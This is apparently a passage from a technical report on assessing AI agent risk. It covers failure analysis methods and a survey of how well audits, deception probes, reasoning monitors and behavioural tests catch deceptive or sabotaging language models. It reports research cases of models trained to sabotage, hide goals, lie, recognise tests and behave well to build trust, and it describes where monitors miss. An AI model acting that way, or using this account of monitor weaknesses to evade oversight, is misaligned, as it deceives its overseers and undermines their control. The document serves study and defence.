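These two failures get the same score, although one could ruin the insurer before anyone noticed and the other is a regular nuisance for the bookkeepers. *Application of Failure Modes and Effects Analysis in the Engineering Design Process* raises this objection using the example of a score of 600, which could describe a severe but rare failure or a mild but frequent one.

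Multiplying these ratings is unsound because they are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the insurer relabelled its worst severity category from 10 to 20, the categories would stay in the same order and the agent would be no different, but the score for the leaked database would double to 400. The ranking of the two failures would therefore depend on an arbitrary label.

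The scales that Mercolli and colleagues borrow from radiotherapy show that ranks can be far from proportional to probabilities. A detection rating of 1 means a failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping notice, and a rating of 10 means the chance is more than 1 in 5. This tenfold increase in the rating corresponds to at least a 2,000-fold increase in the chance of a miss.

The top of this scale is a particular problem for AI because a monitor that misses 21% of cases gets the same score, 10, as one that misses 99%. The insurer could therefore raise its detection rate from 1% to 79% without changing its score.

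Mercolli and colleagues work through the example of a generic machine-learning tool that helps physicians read medical scans. They score a hardware failure at 1 × 5 × 1 = 5 and an unreliable model at 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. The detection rating of 10 is a cautious default for a clinic that knows nothing about the model's reliability. At the next stage, where physicians interpret the output, the same faulty output gets a detection rating of only 2, so the rating depends on the whole workflow around the tool. They present their ratings as purely illustrative and question whether multiplying them is meaningful.

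The car industry's 2019 handbook, published jointly by the American and German industry bodies AIAG and VDA, replaced the product of the ratings with a table that assigns each combination a high, medium or low action priority. This avoids multiplying ranks as if they were quantities, although the analyst still starts from ranks. The table also gives detection a low weight, which may suit car parts better than AI agents, because AI developers have much less experience than carmakers of how their products fail.

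Multiplying the ratings also causes a problem in the deceptive-alignment example from Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. If an analyst turns their verbal ratings into 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 10 for detection, the product is 200, the same as for the misfiled invoices and well short of the "extreme criticality score" that the paper describes. The paper may well be right that the failure deserves serious study, but the reasons are its severity and poor detection considered separately, and the product hides both.

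For AI, FMEA is most useful without the scores. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a table of AI failures with their causes, warning signs and controls, but no ratings. For unsafe actions by an agent, the warning signs include access to credentials and actions outside the assigned task, and the controls include narrower permissions and an independent check before the action takes effect. The insurer could fill in such a table for each of the agent's functions and see which failures have no warning sign. FMEA is therefore the right choice when the company can list what the system does and needs to decide where to add checks. Where somebody has measured a miss rate, the insurer should record it as a percentage instead of a rank.

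### Event trees

An event tree follows a problem through each point where someone might stop it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of containing the flaw. An audit before release catches 60% of such flaws, and monitoring during use catches 70% of the rest. An uncaught flaw has an 18% chance of causing harm over two years, the figure the delay formula gives without detection. Now suppose 10,000 companies are in the insurer's position.

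| Stage | Agents with an undetected flaw |
|---|---|
| Before the audit | 1,000 |
| After the audit | 400 |
| After monitoring | 120 |
| Of which cause harm within two years | about 22 |

The chance of harm is therefore 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.18, or 0.22%. With no detection it would be 0.10 × 0.18, or 1.8%, about eight times as high.

Because the tree uses miss rates, the insurer should value an improvement in detection by how much it lowers the miss rate. Raising the audit's detection rate from 60% to 80% halves its miss rate and so halves the risk. An audit that already catches 90% would need to reach only 95% to halve the risk, but the better detection already is, the less absolute risk remains to remove.

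An event tree can also include how staff respond to alerts. In the calculation above, they always act in time. If they do so in only 80% of cases, 56 of the 280 flaws that monitoring catches are as dangerous as undetected ones, and the chance of harm rises to 0.32%. The insurer might find it cheaper to have someone on call at night than to buy a better monitor.

The probabilities may change over time. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing detector, where attackers use what they learned from 100 failed attempts to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and identical will therefore underestimate the chance of an eventual breach. The insurer faces the same problem if outsiders try to manipulate its agent by email.

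An event tree suits a single path to harm with clear stages and at least a rough estimate for each stage. It is a poor tool for discovering paths the analyst hasn't thought of.

### When safeguards fail together

The 0.22% figure depends on monitoring catching 70% of the flaws that the audit missed. The insurer probably knows only that monitoring catches 70% of flaws in general, and the flaws that survive an audit may be unusually hard to find. If monitoring catches only 40% of them, the chance of harm is 0.43%.

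The table shows how 1,000 flawed agents divide in each case. Monitoring would catch 700 of the 1,000 in both columns.

| | Independent detectors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Both would catch the flaw | 420 | 540 |
| Only the audit would catch it | 180 | 60 |
| Only monitoring would catch it | 280 | 160 |
| Neither would catch it | 120 | 240 |
| Chance of harm | 0.22% | 0.43% |

This is an example of common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. The insurer's auditors and its monitor might both rely on an activity log that omits certain actions. They might use the same AI model to read that log, or the same team might have designed both around the failures it thought of.

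Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that the components are conditionally independent. Here, conditional independence means that when a flaw is present, monitoring is equally likely to miss it whether or not the audit did. They cite the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

Even without such evidence, the insurer can set lower and upper limits on the chance of harm. At best, monitoring catches every flaw that the audit misses, and the chance of harm is zero. At worst, all 300 of the flaws that monitoring misses are among the 400 that the audit misses, and the chance of harm is 0.54%. If that upper figure is acceptable, the insurer doesn't need to know how much the two detectors' misses overlap.

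If it isn't acceptable, testing each detector separately won't help, because both columns above have the same individual detection rates, 60% and 70%. The insurer would have to run both detectors on the same planted cases and count how many escape both. It could also add a safeguard that relies on evidence other than the agent's log, such as a daily limit on how many customer records can leave the network. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend sending an agent's actions through an independent checkpoint that the agent cannot disable or alter.

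### Counting one gap twice

Analysts underestimate risk when they count two protections that can fail from the same cause as independent. They can also overestimate it by counting one gap in detection as several dangers. On a checklist, an assessor might give the agent risk points for weak detection, then more for an opaque model, inadequate testing and poor oversight. If all four entries refer to the insurer being unable to see what the agent is doing, the total counts that problem four times.

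The same thing can happen in an event tree. Suppose the insurer learns that the audit catches only 40% of flaws instead of 60%. The analyst should change only the audit's rate, which raises the overall chance of harm from 0.22% to 0.32%. But a worried analyst might also raise the chance of a flaw from 10% to 15%, because the flaw is hard to find, and the chance that an uncaught flaw causes harm from 18% to 27%, because nobody will notice in time. The 18% was already an estimate for a flaw that nothing catches. With all three changes, the overall chance of harm comes to 0.73%, more than twice the correct figure.

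*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about forecasting catastrophe from AI, illustrates the general mistake of counting the same evidence twice with a story about Abraham Lincoln. When a visitor claimed that a second source confirmed his news, Lincoln replied that hearing the same story through two channels did not make it any stronger.

The insurer can check for double counting by imagining that a perfect detector became available tomorrow and asking which numbers in the model would change. If the chance that the agent has a flaw would fall before anyone had used the detector, that number already includes some of the detection problem. The test is also useful for FMEA. In the hospital example, the faulty model output appears both as a failure of the tool and as a cause of misinterpretation by physicians, so adding the two rows' scores would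 partly count the same problem twice.

### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram puts a critical event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the left might prevent the event, and barriers on the right might limit the damage. For the insurer, the critical event is customer records leaving the company. Possible causes include a hidden flaw, a manipulated email or access granted by mistake. The audit goes on the left because it might prevent the leak, and an alert that lets staff cut off the agent after the first hundred records goes on the right.

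This layout separates detection that prevents a leak from detection that limits the damage. An assessor who draws the diagram may find that the insurer has spent its entire budget on preventing leaks and has no way to notice one.

The left half is a fault tree, which works backwards from an event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts look for the smallest such combinations, known as minimal cut sets. One set for the insurer consists of a flaw, a failed audit, a failed monitor and permission to send files outside. If the audit and the monitor both depend on one log, that log's failure replaces two items in the set, and the insurer has one fewer barrier than it thought. Removing the permission would block this path without any detection.

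Touzet and colleagues sketch a bow-tie diagram for a much larger event, the loss of effective human control over a powerful AI agent. Deceptive alignment is one of the causes, and the preventive barriers include interpretability tools and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Multiplying the failure rates of these barriers would probably underestimate the risk, because successful deception could defeat more than one of them at once. The diagram does not show this shared weakness unless someone marks it.

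A bow-tie diagram is the best choice for a meeting where managers must agree on who is responsible for each barrier. It can also organise a calculation, but the calculation must account for weaknesses the barriers share, just as it must with an event tree.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared weakness directly. It's a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

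The insurer could add to its model whether each flaw is obvious or subtle. Suppose half of all flaws are obvious, and both detectors always catch those. The audit catches 20% of subtle flaws and monitoring catches 40%. Overall, the audit still catches 60% of flaws and monitoring 70%. But every flaw the audit misses is subtle, so monitoring catches only 40% of those. The model then produces the 0.43% chance of harm without any special adjustment.

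The network also gives the chance that a flaw is present after a clean result. Assuming no false alarms, if the audit and the monitor both find nothing, that chance falls from 10% to 1.3% when the detectors are independent, but only to 2.6% with the shared weakness. The second clean result is weaker evidence in that case because both detectors tend to miss the same flaws.

*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* applies a Bayesian network to a much less certain question. It estimates a 1.68% chance that by 2070 a misaligned AI system with general abilities will cause an existential catastrophe, one that threatens humanity's future. The estimate is 5.32% if someone builds such a system by then.

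Two of the inputs concern detection. The author estimates a 50% chance that by 2070 the people who deploy the AI system can no longer understand its full capabilities, and a 40% chance that they don't understand the surrounding system well enough to recognise misuse, misalignment or loss of control. The author specialises in modelling complex inferences and disclaims expertise in AI. The author gives reasons why each problem might become worse or better, but no measurements from which to derive either estimate.

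The network may also omit a common cause, a mistake the essay itself warns against. Neither of these inputs has a cause in the diagram, so the network treats them as independent and gives a 20% chance that both problems occur together. But according to the essay, growing complexity makes both problems worse, and better inspection tools make both easier to manage. If the problems overlapped completely, the chance of having both would be 40%.

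Touzet and colleagues point out that the arrows in a Bayesian network are strong assumptions and hard to validate. An analyst can at least see and debate them, which is difficult with a single expert's overall estimate. A Bayesian network works well when several pieces of evidence share causes and the assessor expects to update the estimate as test results arrive. For one flaw and two detectors, the joint table above is easier to explain.

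### System-theoretic analysis

Unlike these methods, which all identify something that fails, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works as intended.

At the insurer, the security team controls the agent by granting or revoking permissions, and learns what the agent is doing from logs and alerts. Suppose the log lists each task the agent completes but not which records it opened. The agent sends out customer data during a task that looks routine, and the team sees a completed task and leaves the permissions alone. The log has worked as designed and the team has followed its procedure, but the accident happens because the team had no feedback showing that it needed to act.

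In STPA, the team's failure to revoke the permissions is an unsafe control action. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing, unnecessary, badly timed, or lasts for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for reasons. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* includes missing, incorrect and delayed feedback among them, and also considers an AI system that manipulates the information its controllers receive. The controllers may also misunderstand how the system works, for instance because conditions have changed since testing and the monitoring hasn't detected the change.

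Several of the paper's other scenarios could still happen with perfect detection. An AI system may act faster than people can respond, or the people in charge may see the problem and refuse to switch the system off because they depend on it, as the insurer might if the agent processed all its claims. An event tree that ended at "monitor raises alert" would leave out both possibilities.

Pan and colleagues describe a similar accident in which no part is obviously broken. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, its language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. An FMEA that examined the search tool, the model and the technician separately could easily miss the problem, because it lies in the information passed between them.

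Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends traditional techniques for risks that follow a linear path and STPA for those that arise from feedback loops and interactions. The insurer's agent has both kinds of risk. The path from a flaw to a leak is fairly linear, but there is also a feedback loop in which months without an alarm lead managers to widen the agent's permissions, even though the monitor would have missed most problems. The insurer should do the STPA first to find out which branches belong in the tree.

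STPA does not estimate probabilities, so the insurer cannot use it to determine whether a better log is worth the money. The published evidence for using it on AI is also modest. The loss-of-control paper covers one simple arrangement, with human controllers and an AI system already in use, and leaves out interactions among several agents. It demonstrates the method on a hypothetical agent that searches chat messages for bomb threats, and it does not compare STPA with other approaches.

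### Detection inside expert estimates

Some published models have no separate place for detection. Touzet and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others that calculates the likelihood of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The last term must include the chance that somebody notices the misuse in time. An expert who puts that term at 10% might believe that defenders are good at spotting attacks, or that attacks usually fail anyway. Only one of these beliefs makes better detection look valuable. An analyst could split the term into the chance that nobody stops the misuse and the chance of harm if nobody does.

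The same difficulty affects a study by Murray, a co-author of the SaferAI review, on estimating the risk of cyber attacks. Cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could complete, and estimated how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to succeed at a particular step of an attack. This is a sensible way to connect a test score to a real risk, but each estimate is a single figure that presumably already accounts for the defenders. Multiplying it by a separate probability of escaping detection would then count detection twice.

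Expert judgement is often the only option where no data exist. Touzet and colleagues recommend training experts to give calibrated probabilities, so that events they rate at 20% happen about 20% of the time. They also recommend diverse panels and structured procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates and revise them after seeing a summary of the group's reasoning. These steps can reduce individual biases, but they don't help much if the whole panel lacks experience of the failure, which is likely for misbehaviour that nobody has learned to detect.

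### Ranges for an unknown detection rate

When nobody knows a detection rate, an analyst can use a range of values. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a value at random for each uncertain input, calculates the risk, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of results.

Suppose the insurer thinks the audit catches between 40% and 80% of flaws, and that monitoring catches between 10% and 70% of the flaws the audit missed. It treats every value within each range as equally likely and keeps the other numbers from the event tree. The result depends on whether the two rates vary independently or together.

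| How the two rates vary | Average chance of harm | Middle 90% of results |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.43% | 0.18% to 0.77% |
| Together | 0.47% | 0.13% to 0.91% |

If the rates vary independently, a high value for one often offsets a low value for the other, which narrows the range. But the insurer may have been too optimistic about both detectors for the same reason, such as testing both on planted flaws that were easier to find than real ones. A simulation with many inputs can produce a narrow range only because the analyst let every input vary independently.

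*Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* also runs simulations, with 10,000 samples for each year. It gives the two detection inputs a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points each, and reports its 1.68% result with a standard deviation of 1.25 points. That spread reflects the uncertainty the author assigned to the inputs. It doesn't cover the possibility that the network is missing an arrow or a route to catastrophe.

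Touzet and colleagues point out that a simulation with poor inputs gives poor outputs. For high-stakes decisions, they favour presenting a family of risk curves, so that decision-makers can see how far the experts disagree. The insurer could similarly show the results under its most pessimistic and most optimistic assumptions about detection, instead of averaging them.

A Monte Carlo simulation is the right choice when several inputs are uncertain and the analyst has some basis for their ranges. If only the detection rate is in doubt, it's simpler to work backwards from the decision. Suppose the insurer will accept a 0.5% chance of harm over two years and trusts its estimate that the audit catches 60% of flaws. Monitoring then has to catch at least 31% of the flaws the audit missed. The insurer only needs enough evidence to judge whether the true rate is above or below 31%, not a precise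 estimate.

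## Estimating the chance of catching misbehaviour

The insurer in the previous section can accept its AI agent if monitoring catches at least 31% of the flaws that the audit missed. The insurer needs planted cases to find out whether monitoring meets this threshold.

The insurer starts by defining the misbehaviour and planting examples of it among harmless cases. People who don't know which cases contain a planted flaw then run the detector on all of them. The insurer sets the alarm threshold at a false alarm rate its staff can handle, and counts the planted cases the detector misses. It reports the miss rate with an interval that reflects how few cases it had. Finally, it lowers the detection rate to allow for differences between planted flaws and real ones. Published experiments differ widely on how large this adjustment should be.

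### Defining the misbehaviour

A coding agent that deletes a failing test and reports success is misbehaving, but researchers disagree about when such a report counts as deception.

*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang et al., 2025), a survey of the field, defines deception by its effects. A message is deceptive if it leaves the recipient with a belief that conflicts with the system's own, the recipient acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. By this definition, the agent's report is deceptive if the user accepts the work and the agent earns a reward for it, whatever the agent intended.

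Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, use a narrower definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They want to catch strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. If training had taught the agent to end every task by claiming success, its report would be a habit and wouldn't count as strategic deception.

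*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model believes to be false. The agent's claim counts as one, because the record of its actions shows that it deleted the test. If it had said only that all the remaining tests pass, the statement would have been misleading but true, and even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would not have flagged it.

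The right definition depends on what the assessor wants to conclude. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful alongside other auditing tools, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. The strong hope is that it will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. The insurer mainly wants to stop leaks, so it can plant leaks and count how many its monitor catches, without determining what the agent believes.

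### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other people try to find it without being told what it is. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was to exploit faults in its reward system, and it had also been trained to conceal that objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

Three of the four teams found the flaw, a detection rate of 75%, but with only four attempts the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. Because all four teams examined the same model, the result gives some information about variation between teams but very little about variation between flaws.

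People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the game many times. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each examination and succeeded if any of them was right.

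With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the target's internal workings helped with some of the easier models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

How the researchers planted the flaw affected the investigator's success about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned the flaw from documents and had milder training against confessing it. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confession. Success varied even more between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60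 of 64 attempts but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64.

An assessor should not copy the 58% into a risk model. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment provides no false alarm rate. Sheshadri and colleagues say that narrow training like theirs may leave traces that make the resulting flaws easier to find than flaws that develop on their own. On the other hand, they used a fairly small investigator model and think further work on its tools would improve the results. The 896 attempts with each tool cover only 14 behaviours, so an interval that treated them as 896 independent cases would be far too narrow.

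Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each of the five models. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which were saboteurs.

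The auditor classified all five models correctly, estimating the probability of being a saboteur at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each harmless model. The sample is again small, so catching all three saboteurs is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and raising no false alarms on the two harmless models is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 84%.

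On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it lost them among thousands of others when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The human found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The detection rate therefore applies to the whole procedure, including the human review, and a developer that later dropped that review could no longer rely on the same rate.

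These saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, and the study's title rightly limits the claim to overt sabotage. It would have been alarming if the audit had missed them, so its success shows only that it can pass an easy test.

### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

An auditor with five models can look into every suspicion, but a company that monitors an AI system in daily use can't. Suppose the company has a million transcripts, ten of which contain misbehaviour, and its monitor has a 99% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. The monitor would flag about 10,000 harmless transcripts along with about ten that contain misbehaviour.

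| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 10 | about 10 |
| No misbehaviour | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

About one flag in a thousand is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each, finding the ten bad transcripts takes more than 800 hours. For half of the flags to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

The company could give the flagged transcripts a second, more expensive check. If this check catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about nine real cases and 100 false alarms remain. That is manageable, but the overall detection rate falls from 99% to 89%. The calculation also assumes the two checks raise false alarms independently.

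A detection rate is only useful together with the false alarm rate at which it was measured, because a monitor that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

### Reading deception from a model's internal activity

A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small statistical classifier that looks for a pattern in them, such as one that appears when the model is lying. Probes take little compute and don't depend on the model reporting its own misbehaviour.

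Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues designed an influential probe in 2025. They gave a model the same factual statements under instructions to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the training ignores the end of each statement, so the probe cannot simply learn whether the statement is true. The original team then tested the probe on quite different cases, including a model that conceals insider trading.

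The probe's AUROC was above 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't give the detection rate at any particular threshold.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%. The probe therefore missed about 27% of deceptive responses, compared with the 4% or less implied by the original result.

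Later studies found that such probes often fail on new kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested the same design on ten sets of examples and got an average AUROC of 0.689, while the best single alternative reached 0.721. When they picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results, the average rose to 0.797, but nobody can choose a probe that way before using it. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and build a probe for it.

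In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on one kind of deception and tested them on others. These are the AUROC figures for the largest of the four models.

| Training cases | Tested on simple false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple false answers | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

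Each probe was almost perfect on the kind of case it was trained on. Most of the other figures are close to chance or worse. A figure of 0.15 means the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples in one set, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. The probes flagged these examples as reliably as real lies, so they may have been recognising the instruction rather than the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) raises a similar concern about one of the Goldowsky-Dill probes, which scored 0.862 on a test with deceptive personas but only 0.170 on a test of whether it confused lying with compliance.

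Better training data can repair some of this. Changes in writing style, such as answering like a pirate, had reduced the probes on Kumar's largest model to chance level. After training on four styles, they averaged 0.983 on four styles that were not in the training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, restricted a probe to a few broad patterns in the activations, chosen with a language model's help. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best achievable one on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging.

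The most encouraging result comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, who collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained larger probes that combine information from many parts of the model. In simulated office tasks where an agent secretly pursued a second goal, their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest AI monitor that could read only the agent's actions.

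They also tested two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, so a detector could not distinguish them by their words alone. A probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues had found earlier probes ineffective in this kind of setting, where models had learned to lie through training. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases correctly identified. Three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but between 0.50 and 0.65 when training had taught it to.

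The new result is good evidence that the earlier failures were at least partly due to narrow training data and simple probes. But it comes from one team, covers planted goals, and relies on mostly artificial training transcripts. In one set of long coding tasks, broad questions about misconduct produced false positives, so the team asked the agent specifically whether it had acted on a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what to look for may not be able to ask such a specific question. At a 3% false alarm rate, the million transcripts above would produce about 30,000 false alarms, so this probe would need a stricter threshold or a second check.

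### Whether planted deception is real deception

All these rates depend on correctly labelled test cases. Smith and colleagues think researchers still lack the examples needed to evaluate a detector of strategic deception.

Role-play is one reason. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. There has been an incident nobody else knows about, and the President is asking whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and gaze. By the test's rules this is dishonest, but it reads like role-play. Smith and colleagues found that several models rated most prompts of this kind as much less plausible than real ones. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

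A prompt may also change what a model believes. After Gemini received a prompt saying that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very difficult to convince it otherwise. If Gemini really believed this, it was not lying when it called itself Qwen.

Mislabelled cases can raise or lower the measured detection rate. If acting is labelled as deception, a detector that correctly ignores the acting will appear to miss deception, while one that flags it will appear to catch deception.

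Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 models of their own and checked the beliefs more carefully. One of these models believes its user is a woman. It denies knowing the user's gender when asked, but it uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

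Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, make a broader criticism of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and saw human qualities in the animals that were not there. Summerfield and colleagues see the same risk in dramatic stories about AI models, and ask for clearer theories and more rigorous experiments.

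Smith and colleagues share much of this concern and draw on animal research. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may understand that it is misleading its owner, or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to change what the owner seems to believe and see whether the dog changes its behaviour. Similarly, a single transcript in which a model says something false can't show whether it planned to mislead anyone.

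One reply is that some transcripts contain much better evidence than an anecdote about an ape, because the model writes down its plan. Smith and colleagues accept that a clearly stated intention to deceive generally makes the label unambiguous. Another reply is that a company needs to stop harmful conduct whatever the motive, and Chen and colleagues leave intention out of their definition for a related reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues also point to incidents in 2026 in which agents broke out of their test environments and tried to mislead people, while seeming to know that their overseers would object.

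These replies justify building monitors for harmful conduct, but they don't make a detection rate valid for strategic deception if the test cases were really role-play. The criticism also affects two numbers in a risk model. Weak evidence of scheming is a reason to lower the estimated chance that a model schemes, but it is no reason to think a detector would catch a scheming model.

### Monitoring written reasoning

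Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a monitor, usually another AI model, can read it. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives developers a valuable but fragile chance to notice bad intentions before a model acts on them.

In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, a judge that read the written reasoning achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on models that had learned to lie through training, well above the 0.50 to 0.65 of the other detectors. But the team had used the same kind of written reasoning to verify that those models held hidden beliefs. A model that kept its belief out of its reasoning would have failed that check, so it could not have appeared in the test as a missed case. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains the high score.

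Smith and colleagues describe the same problem with using written reasoning to label cases. If a model deceives without writing it down, the case gets labelled as honest. Researchers can then measure how often a monitor catches deception that appears in the reasoning, but not how often it misses the rest.

The share of misbehaviour that doesn't show in a model's written reasoning may be small at present, at least for complicated schemes. Smith and colleagues report that current models struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out their thoughts. They expect this limitation to weaken as models do more computation between words, or if developers adopt designs that reason without ordinary language. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that developers have repeatedly and accidentally put training pressure on models' written reasoning, which may make it a less faithful guide to what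 the models do.

OpenAI found in December 2025 that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In September 2026 it said that monitorability had fallen with its model GPT-6 Astra. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore not apply to its successor, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests can miss misbehaviour even if the monitor reads every transcript perfectly, since a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could often tell test transcripts from real ones. The same year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental run.

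Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of scenarios if it thought they were real, but always behaves well when it recognises a test. An auditor runs 100 scenarios and notices any misbehaviour.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that the audit finds misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 20.6% | 98% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 99% | 5% |

If the model recognises 20.6% of the scenarios as tests, the detection rate falls only slightly, because the auditor still has about 80 scenarios that work. The rate falls sharply only when the model recognises nearly all of them. But the relevant figure is the share recognised among scenarios that offer a real opportunity to misbehave. If those are also the most theatrical scenarios, a model could recognise 20% of tests overall but almost all of the tests that offer such an opportunity.

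A model's awareness of being tested does damage only if it changes the model's behaviour. In one test scenario, for example, an employee pressed one of Anthropic's planted saboteurs to release another model without permission. It refused, after reasoning in writing that refusing might build trust if this was a test and would give it more chances for sabotage later. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

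Models don't always write down such suspicions. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, describes a tool that translates a model's activations into readable text. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed evaluation awareness that the model had not expressed. The number of written remarks about being tested is therefore a minimum estimate of how often a model suspects a test.

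METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model. It disagreed mainly about the alignment assessment's sensitivity, meaning how well the assessment would detect a problem. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that similar cases remained undetected.

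Models' awareness of being tested also makes improvements between models hard to interpret. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 11 models in more than 1,000 scenarios designed to tempt them into deception and similar conduct. Its "detection rates", from 14.45% to 72.72%, are how often the tests recorded risky behaviour, not the share of real cases that a detector caught. Newer generations of models showed much less risky behaviour in the tests. They could be safer, but the paper suggests that they may also be getting better at recognising tests.

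Evaluators can measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as well as how it behaves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models, acting as research assistants at an AI company, would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well the models could tell such tests from real use, and how inclined they were to do so. If a model can't tell the difference even when asked, its good behaviour in the test is much stronger evidence of how it will behave in real use. Evaluators can also make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations from a product, which measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

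### Adjusting the measured rate

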